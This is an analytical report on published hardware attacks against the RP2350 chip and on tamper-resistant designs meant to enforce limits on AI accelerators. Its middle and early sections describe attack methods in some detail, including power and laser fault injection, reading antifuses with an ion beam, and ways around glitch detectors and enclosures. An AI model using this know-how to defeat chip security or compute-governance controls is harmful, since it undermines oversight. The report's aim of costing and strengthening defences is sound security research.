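Most published attacks target different chips, so an attack's low price may mean either a cheap method or a weak target. The RP2350, the microcontroller in Raspberry Pi's AES challenge, allows a fairer comparison. Five teams broke its first version, A2, using voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses, a laser and an ion beam. A sixth team later broke the revised version, A4. All six targeted data in the same one-time-programmable (OTP) memory.

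### The chip's defences and the contest

Secure boot on the RP2350 checks the firmware's signature against the fingerprint of a public key in OTP memory. The same memory holds decryption keys and permanent settings, and each 128-byte page has a lock that controls who can read it.

One of the settings disables debugging, which would otherwise let anyone with a cable stop the processor and read its memory. Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* that the chip stores eight copies of this setting and disables debugging if at least three are set.

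Two further defences target glitching. Four detectors spread over the die reset the chip when they sense a disturbance. A redundancy coprocessor lets the boot code check that its steps ran in the right order and that duplicate values agree, and halts the chip if either check fails. The coprocessor can also delay each instruction by a random time of up to 127 clock cycles. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) states that the detectors work less well at slow clock speeds, which the chip uses during start-up.

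Raspberry Pi hired specialists to test the chip before launch, then opened a contest in August 2024. Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?* offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a 128-bit secret from a locked chip within 30 days. Contestants had the boot code and could buy a test board that gave easy access to the chip's supply lines.

Nobody won in the first month, which made the chip look much more secure than it was. The company doubled the prize to $20,000, extended the deadline to the end of the year and received four valid entries. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, it paid all four in full, so the prizes cost it $80,000.

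### Two faults in the power supply

Aedan Cullen, an independent researcher, attacked the chip at start-up, as it reads its permanent settings from the OTP memory, which has its own power pin. To detect interference with these reads, the chip also reads a known "guard" value and stops if the value is wrong. Cullen found that if he cut power to that pin just after a guard read, the memory kept returning the guard value in place of the settings.

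The chip read the guard value as settings, which happened to turn on debugging and start the chip's second type of processor core, which secure boot does not cover. Reading out the secret was then easy. Storing the debug setting eight times did not help, because the fault produced the same wrong value for every copy.

Keysight reports that Cullen worked this out from images of the chip, datasheets and patents, and puts the cost of the equipment at well under $1,000. Matthias Kesenheimer later repeated the attack with the PicoGlitcher, a tool he designed. It costs less than €30 to build, according to *Matthias Kesenheimer's PicoGlitcher Turns a Raspberry Pi Pico Into a Python-Powered Fault Injector*. *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico* reports that 2.5% of tries succeeded, or one in 40 on average. Repeating the attack still takes some skill with a circuit board, since it involves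 cutting a connection. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (2026), an account of another replication, describes several pitfalls and calls the hardware expensive.

Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham glitched the main supply instead. The chip can restart in several ways, one of which runs code at any address the caller chooses, without checking a signature. Only firmware that has already passed secure boot should be able to request this kind of restart. Muench loaded his own code into memory, sent an ordinary restart command over USB, and used a glitch to skip one instruction. The chip then restarted without the signature check and ran his code.

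Raspberry Pi had protected the code that receives the restart command against glitches. The code that carries out the command was unprotected, because its programmers assumed that its inputs were already safe. In their joint conference talk, Muench, Cullen and colleagues (*Security through Transparency*, 2025) explain that the glitch detectors missed the disturbance because they were calibrated for a 150 MHz clock, and the USB code runs on a slower one.

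Muench called the work a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. Nobody has published a price for his equipment, though Keysight describes both voltage attacks as relatively inexpensive. His labour probably cost far more than the equipment. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, three months of work costs 30 times as much as a $1,000 bench.

### Two ways around the glitch detectors

Raspberry Pi separately commissioned Hextree, its partner in the contest, to evaluate the detectors. At the highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. Hextree spent most of its effort on electromagnetic pulses, which disturb a small area of the die and leave detectors elsewhere unaffected. An attacker can also practise against the detectors on an unlocked chip. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* notes that the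 chip can report what its detectors sense without resetting, which helps an attacker tune a glitch.

Hextree's attack needed two faults. Before the chip accepts commands over USB, its boot code locks the protected OTP pages. The code calculates each lock value twice and compares the results. The team disturbed two instructions in this routine, and the lock bits ended up in a position that the hardware ignores. The page stayed unlocked, so the team could read and write it over USB. Raspberry Pi says the double fault works "with reasonable reliability". Neither company has published the cost of the equipment or the labour.

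Hextree also found that an attacker can measure the coprocessor's random delays through a side channel. Raspberry Pi now advises customers not to use the delays, because in practice they can make it easier to time a fault.

Kévin Courdesses avoided the detectors with a laser he built himself, which Keysight estimated cost less than €1,000. He ground away part of the package and aimed at the back of the die. He injected a single fault after the chip had copied the firmware into its working memory and before it computed the fingerprint for the signature check. The fault made the chip compute the fingerprint of a different, correctly signed program that he supplied, so the check passed and the chip ran his unsigned firmware.

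The laser had to hit the right instruction once, and nothing later in the start-up process compared the program the chip had checked with the one it ran. Courdesses, who writes as courk, published the manufacturing files for the whole machine in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025). He built it and completed the attack within the contest's five months.

### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

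The security company IOActive read the OTP memory directly. Each bit is an antifuse, a transistor with an insulating layer about a nanometre thick. A high voltage writes a 1 by puncturing the insulator, which leaves a conducting path. An electron microscope cannot resolve the puncture. The memory's supplier had called reading the bits by physical attack "virtually impossible".

A more powerful type of microscope can show the damage, but only in a tiny slice cut from the chip. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) report a quote of just over $3,000 per slice and estimate that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

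They used passive voltage contrast instead, a technique that laboratories normally use to find defects. It shows differences in voltage, so the puncture itself can remain invisible:

1. The team dissolved the package and polished away the upper wiring.
2. A focused ion beam (FIB) removed the last of the metal and exposed the contacts of the memory cells.
3. The same beam, at a low current, scanned the cells and deposited positive charge on them.
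4. In a cell that held a 1, the charge escaped through the puncture and the contact looked bright. In a blank cell it stayed, and the contact looked dark.

Each contact serves two cells, so it looks bright if either or both hold a 1. If the second cell in every pair is blank, the image reveals the whole key. This is common because customers often store one key in an otherwise empty page. If the second cells hold random data, three quarters of the pairs look bright, and an attacker cannot determine about 96 bits of a 128-bit key. Zonenberg and colleagues tried once to read the two cells separately and failed, but they think it is possible.

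Mapping cells to addresses took two chips and about three days. After that, each target needs a day of preparation and a few hours on the FIB. Three hours with an operator would cost about $1,200 at university rental rates. In their slides, Zonenberg and colleagues mention "a few k$ of FIB time". Keysight allows several days per chip, which would cost around $10,000 or more. The lower figure is more convincing for repeat attacks because it comes from the people who did the work.

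The attack destroys the chip, and Raspberry Pi thinks there is a moderate chance that this happens before the attacker extracts the data. Harsh polishing can also ruin the evidence. One early test with a different kind of ion beam turned every antifuse in the memory into a 1.

### The revised chip and Ledger Donjon's attack

Raspberry Pi released the A4 version in July 2025. Its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists fixes for the attacks by Cullen, Muench, Courdesses and Hextree. The company made these fixes by changing only the chip's wiring layers, which also contain the boot code. It withdrew its unsold A2 chips. By then it had sold more than half a million Pico 2-family boards, which use the RP2350, and it could not rewire their chips.

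The A4 did not fix the antifuse weakness. Raspberry Pi instead advises customers to fill the second cell of each pair with the opposite of the first. Every pair then contains a 1, so all the pairs look bright. Raspberry Pi also recommends a different key for each device.

Ledger Donjon, the laboratory that broke the Microchip, Tropic Square and Tangem products, announced an attack on the A4 in September 2026. Its researchers locked a chip according to the contest's rules, set the glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity, and looked for a way around the debug setting. The setting's eight copies in OTP memory were well protected, but a small register, which holds its value only while the chip is running, can override them all. Each function in that register depends on a single bit.

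Nobody outside Raspberry Pi knew where on the die the register was. Plin found it with photon-emission microscopy, which detects the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch. A bit that holds steady emits almost nothing, so he wrote a program that flipped chosen bits of the register over and over. He photographed the back of the chip for 100 seconds while the program ran, then did the same with different bits. Subtracting one image from the other removed most of the light from the rest of the chip.

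The signal was so weak that each comparison needed 200 pairs of images and took about 11 hours. Plin's five comparisons, about 55 hours of exposures in all, pointed to three small regions. He scanned part of one with a laser, covering 0.006% of the chip's logic. Searching all the logic as finely would have taken about 16,600 times as long.

He found two spots, less than two micrometres apart, where a pulse could set a bit in the register. One bit restored debugging on one processor core, and the other gave the debugger access to protected memory. The pulses also set the bits that stop software from changing the register, so firmware could not turn debugging off until the chip restarted.

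This did not expose the secret at first, because the contest's firmware locks the secret's page each time the chip starts. Plin got around the lock with a recovery feature that restarts the chip and halts it before any firmware runs. He then restored debugging with the laser and read the secret. Firmware cannot fully prevent the attack, because none is running when it happens.

Once the laser was calibrated, restoring debugging took as little as five seconds, but an attacker first has to open the package from the back and repair the chip's ground connection. The equipment cost about $250,000. Plin tested only one chip. Other A4 chips have the same layout, so an attacker could probably skip the search but would still have to adjust the laser for each one.

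| Team and method | Equipment | Labour | Result | Does A4 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen: cut power to the OTP memory | Under $1,000; later repeated with a €30 tool | Under five months | Debugging restored, secret read | Yes |
| Muench: voltage glitch, one skipped instruction | No figure published; "relatively inexpensive" | Several months | Unsigned code ran, secret read | Yes |
| Hextree: two electromagnetic faults | No figure published | No figure published | Protected memory open to reading and writing | Yes |
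| Courdesses: one fault with a home-built laser | Under €1,000 | Under five months, including building the laser | Unsigned firmware ran, secret read | Yes |
| IOActive: ion beam and passive voltage contrast | Several hundred thousand dollars, or $200 to $400 an hour | Three days to map the memory, then a day and a few hours per chip | Bits read in combined pairs, chip destroyed | No |
| Ledger Donjon: photon-emission microscopy and two laser faults | About $250,000 | 55 hours of exposures, plus preparation and laser scanning | Debugging restored, secret read | No (found on A4) |

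### How far the repairs raised the price

An attacker could take control of the A2 with less than $1,000 of equipment. The only published way to take control of the A4 used $250,000 of equipment. The repairs raised the price of the known attack beyond a hobbyist's budget, but a firm could still easily afford it. They blocked particular faults, and an attacker with a better laboratory found another way to get the same secret.

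The true increase is probably smaller than 250 times. On either version, an attacker with a few thousand dollars of rented FIB time can still extract a key that the customer stored without the recommended filling. The $250,000 is the price of the bench Ledger Donjon happened to have. Plin has published images of where to aim, so someone repeating the attack may not need the infrared camera. Nobody has shown whether a laser like Courdesses's could set the same bits.

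The attack potential score rises much less than the price. Cullen's attack would score about 18 or 19 points on ENISA's scale: 5 or 6 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment in identification, then 7 for repeating it within a day. Assuming more than a month of work, Ledger Donjon's would score roughly 22 to 28, depending on how an evaluator classed the equipment and the skill needed to repeat the attack. Neither reaches the 31 points needed for the high band.

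After the first contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detection works, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably when the timing is uncertain, and how much a laser attack costs. The company had designed the defences and paid outside experts to test them before launch. A throttle's designer who has had less outside testing should also expect to have overestimated how well the device resists attack.

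### From a one-dollar chip to an accelerator

The comparison is imperfect because the teams had different skills, one attacked a different version of the chip, and the published labour figures are vague. Applying the prices to a data-centre accelerator is a larger problem, because the RP2350 is easier to study in nearly every way.

A hundred spare RP2350s cost $110, far less than a single accelerator. Raspberry Pi publishes the boot code and a detailed datasheet. Anyone can program an unlocked chip, which let Plin make the register flip its bits on command. The owner of an H100 normally cannot run such a program on its security processor and would have to find the target some other way.

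The RP2350 is also made on an older 40 nm process and measures only 5.5 square millimetres, so a laser attacker avoids most of the problems that an H100's size, dense transistors and heat would cause. Zonenberg and colleagues expect their technique to work on antifuses made on other processes, but they have demonstrated it only on this one.

But openness makes a chip look worse than its rivals, because researchers find more flaws in a product they are free to study and can buy for a dollar. The lack of published attacks on an accelerator's security processor is therefore weak evidence that the processor is stronger.

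The contest's goal was to extract a secret, which the owner of a throttled chip may not need. An attacker facing a limit in signed firmware (design A) would want to run unsigned code, as Muench and Courdesses did, but would have to repeat the fault at every start. Ledger Donjon's fault would also last only until a restart. IOActive's method would help only against a throttle that keeps a secret on the chip.

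## What defences add to the price of an attack

A defence can make an attack harder to find, make it more expensive to repeat on each chip, or make the attacker more likely to be caught. Making the attack harder to find does the least to deter an owner who wants to unlock a large fleet, because the owner pays for the research only once. An extra $1 million of research adds $100 per chip to the price of unlocking 10,000 accelerators, while an extra day of laboratory work on each chip adds 10,000 days of work.

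| Defence | Finding the attack | Repeating it on one more chip | Getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret design | Harder, until the design leaks | No change | No change |
| A different key in every chip | No change | Attacker has to extract each key | Regulator can notice a reused key |
| Enclosure that responds to tampering | Failed attempts destroy sample chips | Attacker has to open every box | Destroyed chips stop reporting |
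| Thousands of security blocks | Slightly harder | Attacker has to defeat most of the blocks | No change |
| Seals and inspections | No change | Attacker has to hide the traces | More likely |
| Register of chips | Owner has to account for sample chips | No change | More likely |

ENISA's smartcard tables give no points for the risk of getting caught. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers larger devices such as payment terminals, includes that risk in a factor called window of opportunity. The factor adds 4 points for identification and 5 for exploitation if the attacker needs access for a week or more and risks detection. It adds nothing if the attacker can work unobserved, as the owner of an AI chip normally can. Suppose an attack on an unwatched chip scores 20, which is enhanced-basic on this scale. With inspectors on site,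 the owner could still develop the attack in private on a spare chip, but repeating it under inspection would add 5 points, and the total of 25 would just reach the moderate band.

### Boxes that respond to tampering

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds a circuit board with sensors and erases the keys when the sensors detect an intrusion. The main sensor is a mesh like the ones on smartcard chips, but built into the walls of the box. A small processor inside keeps measuring the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or shorts the mesh. Unlike a smartcard's mesh, this one has a battery and works all the time. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the box treat a dead battery as tampering too. Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. For example, a thermometer can trigger erasure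 before the memory gets cold enough to keep its contents without power.

ENISA lists ways around each of these layers. An attacker can wire a detour around part of the mesh and cut a hole there, short-circuit the mesh's connection to the board, dissolve the resin that fills the box, or disable the battery or the tamper processor. Designers can counter some of these attacks, for example by making the mesh and the resin chemically similar, so that a solvent that removes the resin also destroys the mesh and sets off the alarm. An attacker who owns the device has years to work on it, and ENISA warns evaluators not to underestimate a careful person with a cutting tool and plenty of time.

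Erasure also has to finish before the attacker can stop it. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack on one of its FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. The researchers interfered with the power supply too quickly for the built-in monitor to clear the memory. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and Dana, 2026) shows that attackers can get around both detection and response on current FPGAs without opening them. It also reports that temperature shifts the level at which a sensor reacts, and that ageing may open gaps nobody notices. An accelerator runs hot for years, so its sensors would face both problems.

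Some designs derive the key from the enclosure itself, using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret number. At start-up, the circuit measures the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh and computes the key from them. Drilling through the mesh changes those properties, so the circuit computes the wrong key. The box needs no battery, because the key does not exist while the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring PUFs for AI hardware for this reason.

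*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several drawbacks of protecting a box with a key derived from a physical unclonable function (PUF). Computing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so the box still needs ordinary sensors. The circuit then sends the key along wires that an attacker might probe. A PUF also cannot disable an accelerator directly and can only withhold something the accelerator needs, such as the key to its firmware. If one employee leaked the decrypted firmware, attackers could use it to unlock every chip of that model at almost no further cost.

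### IBM's modules and the top level of FIPS 140-3

Banks have relied on tamper-resistant enclosures for decades. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, and level 3 adds a response when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, as well as protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

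In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. The makers publish little about how the enclosures work, so an attack is harder to find, but this doesn't make it harder to repeat. An attacker also may not need to open the enclosure. Students extracted keys from IBM's older 4758 with legitimate commands, without getting through the hardware.

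Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device, which is the figure a regulator most needs. If opening a box took a technician one week, opening 10,000 would take 200 technicians about a year, and a firm is unlikely to assign that many people. If one attempt in ten also destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the losses would come to $30 million, which is three times the firm's budget, but a state could supply both the technicians and the money.

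### What heat, repairs and false alarms change

A cryptographic module gives off far less heat than an accelerator. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, all of which has to get out through the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues worked out what would happen if a solid copper wall 2 cm thick covered a chip the size of an H100. The temperature difference across the wall is

Δ*T* = (*P*/*A*) × *L*/*k*

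where *P* is the power (700 watts), *A* the chip's area (820 square millimetres), *L* the thickness of the wall and *k* the conductivity of copper (401 watts per metre per degree). That comes to about 42 °C, so with the outside at 20 °C the chip would run at 62 °C, which it can tolerate. But copper alone detects nothing, and a mesh needs insulation. Plastic conducts heat about 2,000 times worse than copper, so a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, placed directly between the chip and its cooler, would add more than 400 °C.

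Designers therefore have to keep an ordinary mesh out of the heat's main path. They could put the cooler inside the box and let liquid carry the heat to a second loop of liquid at the wall. An air-cooled box needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal foam so that no tool could go straight in. Radio waves could then reveal whether anyone had changed the foam's shape. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) covers this kind of sensing, which detects changes inside a device from the way radio waves travel through it. Petrie and Aarne caution that an earlier prototype had been tested only against metal probes.

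Another solution is to make the sensor out of silicon, which conducts heat well. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes the Versal TR line of chips, which AMD announced in November 2026. A second die full of sensors covers the whole back of the main one, and the chip will not start if someone tampers with the second die or removes it. This protects the side from which attackers have used lasers and ion beams. At the H100's power, a silicon layer a tenth of a millimetre thick would make the chip less than 1 °C hotter, not counting the effect of the bond between the dies.

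Versal TR chips are for defence, infrastructure and financial equipment, and are not large AI accelerators. According to PurePC's *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową* (2026), samples will arrive in 2027 and production will start in 2028, so outsiders have not yet had chips to attack. For the older 7-Series FPGAs, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* advises customers at higher risk to consider adding their own enclosure.

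A box around a whole rack is quicker to design than one that fits a particular chip, but an attacker who opens it can reach every accelerator inside. Larger boxes also need repairs more often, and every repair gives someone access to the protected circuits. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a box of eight has a 34% chance of at least one failure that year, and a rack of 72 has a 97.5% chance.

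The manufacturer could instead include spares and seal the box permanently. At the same failure rate, a rack would need to start with about 88 accelerators to have 72 working after four years, or 22% more hardware. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support.

False alarms are also more expensive on an accelerator. After a false alarm, a bank can reload a module's keys from a backup. But erasing keys does not stop an accelerator from computing, so an enclosure that protects a throttle has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest using capacitors to damage the chip with excess voltage, or spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through it that would stop it working once set. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating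 GPUs* (2025) reports tests that destroyed GPUs with explosives, which would require permits, trained staff and approval for shipping. Even one false alarm a year per thousand accelerators would cost the owner of 10,000 about $300,000 a year.

### A guarantee processor inside the box

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed these ideas for a proposal called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a guarantee processor that would share the AI chip's enclosure and sit between the chip and the outside world. The processor could read all data and instructions going in and out, count the chip's work, and block the chip if the owner broke a rule. It would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them.

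This is design B (the throttle with one security processor) inside a protective box. The processor can be small and open-source, so rival governments could audit it without seeing NVIDIA's designs. The tamper response would be separate from the processor, so that nobody could destroy a fleet by hacking its security processors.

The processor also has to encrypt whatever leaves the box. Petrie and Aarne estimate this at about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations an H100 can do each second:

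| Traffic | Bytes per second | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to its main memory | 3 trillion | 11% |
| GPU to GPU | 900 billion | 3% |
| GPU to server processor | 128 billion | 0.5% |

The H100's main memory is in the same package as the processor, so any enclosure around the package avoids the largest of these overheads. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the others. Ansari still regards how much passing all traffic through one processor would reduce performance as an open question.

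Even with the enclosure, design B has a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that an attacker would have to defeat two of them. A thief could also divert accelerators in the supply chain before anyone fits the separate guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues would close this gap by pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator cannot run without its own guarantee processor.

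A prototype being built in 2024 from ordinary parts, for under $5,000 per unit, was not intended to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones at the frontier of AI development. Replacing the network card in existing servers would be quicker, but attackers could more easily separate the add-on from the accelerator.

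### Ten thousand switches on one chip

Design C, Petrie's embedded off-switch, puts the protection into the accelerator's own circuits. Each security block works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not run.
2. A random number generator in the block produces a 128-bit nonce, a number meant for one use only.
3. A microcontroller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizer.
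4. The authorizer signs a licence for each nonce.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation of the gated logic reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the logic stops until a new licence arrives.

The gated logic has to do something the chip needs. It could be a switch that sends data left or right according to one bit of its address. An attacker who cut the block out would also remove the switch, and the chip would produce wrong results.

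The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. If each of the 10,000 blocks on a million chips used two licences a day for five years, the authorizer would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any of the earlier ones would be about 1 in 10²⁵. The owner can intercept or alter the messages, but this doesn't help, because a block accepts only a valid signature on its current nonce. Exporting the nonces may still worry operators of data centres that keep their machines offline. Petrie estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes.

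Most of a block's transistors go into checking the signature. A compact circuit for this needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, whereas a random number generator can need as few as 70. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks take up half a percent of an H100's transistors.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. In smartcards and payment terminals, protection against side channels and glitches takes considerable area, power and design effort. The signature circuit leaves only about 4,000 transistors for the counter, the gated logic and everything else.

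Petrie's paper predates this objection but answers part of it. The main version of the block stores no secret, so it has nothing to leak through a side channel and needs no masking. It does need protection against glitches, and Petrie proposes adding glitch detectors to the blocks but gives no transistor count for them. Ansari is probably right that the blocks would have to grow, but if each were five times larger, 10,000 of them would still take up only 2.5% of an H100's transistors.

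The objection is stronger against the variants that store secrets. Petrie wants to mix several types of block on each chip, so that a flaw in one type does not compromise them all. One type uses AES with a secret key. Petrie gives the area of an AES circuit with side-channel protection as 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm process, which is almost certainly an error, because a single logic gate on that process takes up nearly one square micrometre. If the true figure is 20,000, 10,000 such blocks would need more than 1% of an H100's transistors.

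Another type uses no cryptography. The authorizer knows 10,000 secret bits stored in the block's antifuses, and each licence must contain the 50 that the block requests. An attacker who had kept 100 licences would know up to half of the bits, and so about 25 of the next 50. Guessing the other 25 would take up to 2²⁵ tries, or about a year at one try a second. IOActive's ion-beam method might read the antifuses directly, but it destroyed the chip when used on the RP2350, and every block would have different bits.

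Someone would also have to check the chip's layout for useful computing paths that avoid the blocks, since an owner could rewrite software to use only those paths. Petrie lists enclosures among the further defences, and an enclosure can protect a chip that also has embedded blocks. The attacker would then have to open each enclosure without triggering it before starting on thousands of blocks.

### Seals, inspections and registers

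Tamper evidence leaves traces of an attack that someone can find afterwards. It does not stop the attack, so it needs neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and most data centres already have cameras. ENISA notes that warm air can remove some tamper-evident stickers, while others are hard to lift without leaving a mark. People have apparently defeated seals from the Cold War.

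Even an imperfect seal is useful when an owner has to tamper with many chips. If an owner has opened a fraction *f* of a large fleet, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one opened chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one chip in ten has been opened, inspectors who check 30 chips have a 96% chance of finding at least one that was opened. If one in 100 has been opened, they need to check 300 for a 95% chance, or 600 if they recognise tampering only half the time.

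Suppose a firm has 5,000 accelerators worth $150 million and would lose them all if caught. At a 95% chance of detection, the expected loss is about $142 million. Ten laser benches could process 10,000 accelerators in 12 weeks and would cost $2.5 million. Evidence of tampering can therefore deter a firm from attacks it could easily afford.

This works only if inspectors can visit, the penalty is enforceable and the regulator can tolerate some misuse before discovering it. A firm that unlocked its chips just after an annual visit could finish a training run of several months before the next visit. Cameras shorten the time to discovery. So does requiring each accelerator to send a regular signal that all is well and investigating when one fails to arrive, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. None of this deters a state that has openly left the agreement.

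A seal against glitching also has to enclose the circuit board, because glitching leaves no mark on the silicon. The attacker must reach the chip's supply pins and, in a large fleet, leave a small board in place to repeat the glitch each time the chip starts. If the circuit board is in a sealed box, inspectors can find this attack, as they can with an interposer. O'Gara and colleagues point out, however, that on-site inspections can only be so thorough.

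Researchers are also trying to detect tampering with the chip itself. *Goos-Hanchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) proposes an optical sensor that detects when someone strips material from a package. Inspectors could use it when an attacker has replaced the outer seal with a convincing copy.

A register would track every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nm in 2023. The register would help inspectors notice missing accelerators. It would also make attacks harder to develop, because an owner who ruined 20 chips while practising would have to produce the remains or explain where they went.

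### Stolen keys and altered designs

None of these defences helps if a thief steals the key that signs licences or firmware. The thief can then forge licences that the security blocks accept as valid, without opening an enclosure or breaking a seal. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several organisations and keeping the authorizer's keys in hardware security modules, such as those IBM makes. A module makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computers connected to it may be able to request signatures without copying the key. If several organisations must sign, one such intrusion is not enough.

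Losing the keys would also be a disaster, because every chip would stop working permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, although each backup gives a thief another place to try.

The defences also fail if someone alters the chip's design before manufacture. A hidden circuit that bypasses the licence check would be inside the enclosure from the start, so a tamper sensor would detect no intrusion. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?* reports that a team at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy is looking for ways to open chips and check them for manipulation.

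Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test of the photographic step. Researchers compared electron microscope images of chips with the design files, and their algorithm found 37 of 40 deviations. The three it missed were on the smallest chips, which is a concern for accelerators with much finer features. Only the audit of the design could find a backdoor that is already in the design files, because the finished chip would match them.

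## What national laboratories can do

A state is better placed than any other attacker to steal a signing key or alter a chip's design, but governments rarely disclose their attacks on chips. Some direct evidence comes from US documents that Edward Snowden leaked and from the FBI's effort to open one iPhone. Much of the rest is inference from work that universities and companies have made public.

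### The search for Apple's shared key

From 2006, the CIA sponsored a secret yearly conference, the Jamboree, where researchers discussed ways around new security features in commercial electronics. The Intercept (2015) described the conference using documents from Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Speakers included staff from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

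Two of the 2011 talks were about the Apple A4, the processor in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. Every A4 contains the same group key, along with a user key that is unique to the chip and that Apple keeps no copy of. The group key decrypts the start-up firmware. It cannot sign new firmware, but someone who extracted it could read Apple's code, look for bugs and exploit them on every product with that processor.

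According to the talk abstracts, the researchers wanted the key because US intelligence was "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", and Apple kept fixing them. One team tried to get the key through side channels. According to *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, they had prepared an iPhone 4 for power analysis and studied its radio emissions during AES operations. The other team planned to take the chip apart. *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor* describes comparing the A4 with known Samsung chips to work out what kind of memory held the key and where.

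Both abstracts report progress but not success, about a year after the first A4 product went on sale. A further talk in 2012, Sandia National Laboratories' *Apple A4/A5 Application Processors Analysis*, covered the A4 and its successor, but its listing contains only contact details. The lack of detail could mean a breakthrough or simply tighter secrecy. The researchers were more confident about PCs, claiming in 2010 that they could extract the keys used by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption.

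Academics have since used the side-channel approach on phones, which shows that it was realistic. Vasselle, Maurine and Cozzi recovered a secret AES key from a smartphone's encryption hardware (*Breaking Mobile Firmware Encryption through Near-Field Side-Channel Analysis*). Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues used side channels to guess iPhone passcodes faster (*Let's Take it Offline*, 2021). A phone processor is more like an AI accelerator than a smartcard is, because its encryption circuits share the chip with a lot of other activity.

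The leaked papers also include part of the secret US intelligence budget. One project for defeating commercial security products received $35 million in 2012 and had more than 200 staff. It was to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. If its funding stayed level, that comes to about $700,000 and a year's work by four people for each product, far below the $10 million and 100 people that RAND assigns to a leading state's routine operation. The average may be misleading, because the project covered software and encryption as well as chips, and some products probably got much more than others.

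### One iPhone, two prices

In December 2015 the FBI seized an iPhone 5c used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone was protected by a passcode. Wrong guesses led to increasingly long delays, and the phone could be set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 the US Department of Justice obtained a court order requiring Apple to help. Apple contested the order, and in late March the government dropped its request because the FBI had got in without Apple.

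The FBI bought a method for unlocking the San Bernardino terrorist's iPhone from an outside company. A senator later gave the price as $900,000, according to Courthouse News. A Washington Post story quoted by Schneier (2021), in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone*, identifies the seller as Azimuth Security, an Australian company. Its method was a chain of software exploits that started with a flaw in the code for plug-in accessories, so nobody had to attack the silicon.

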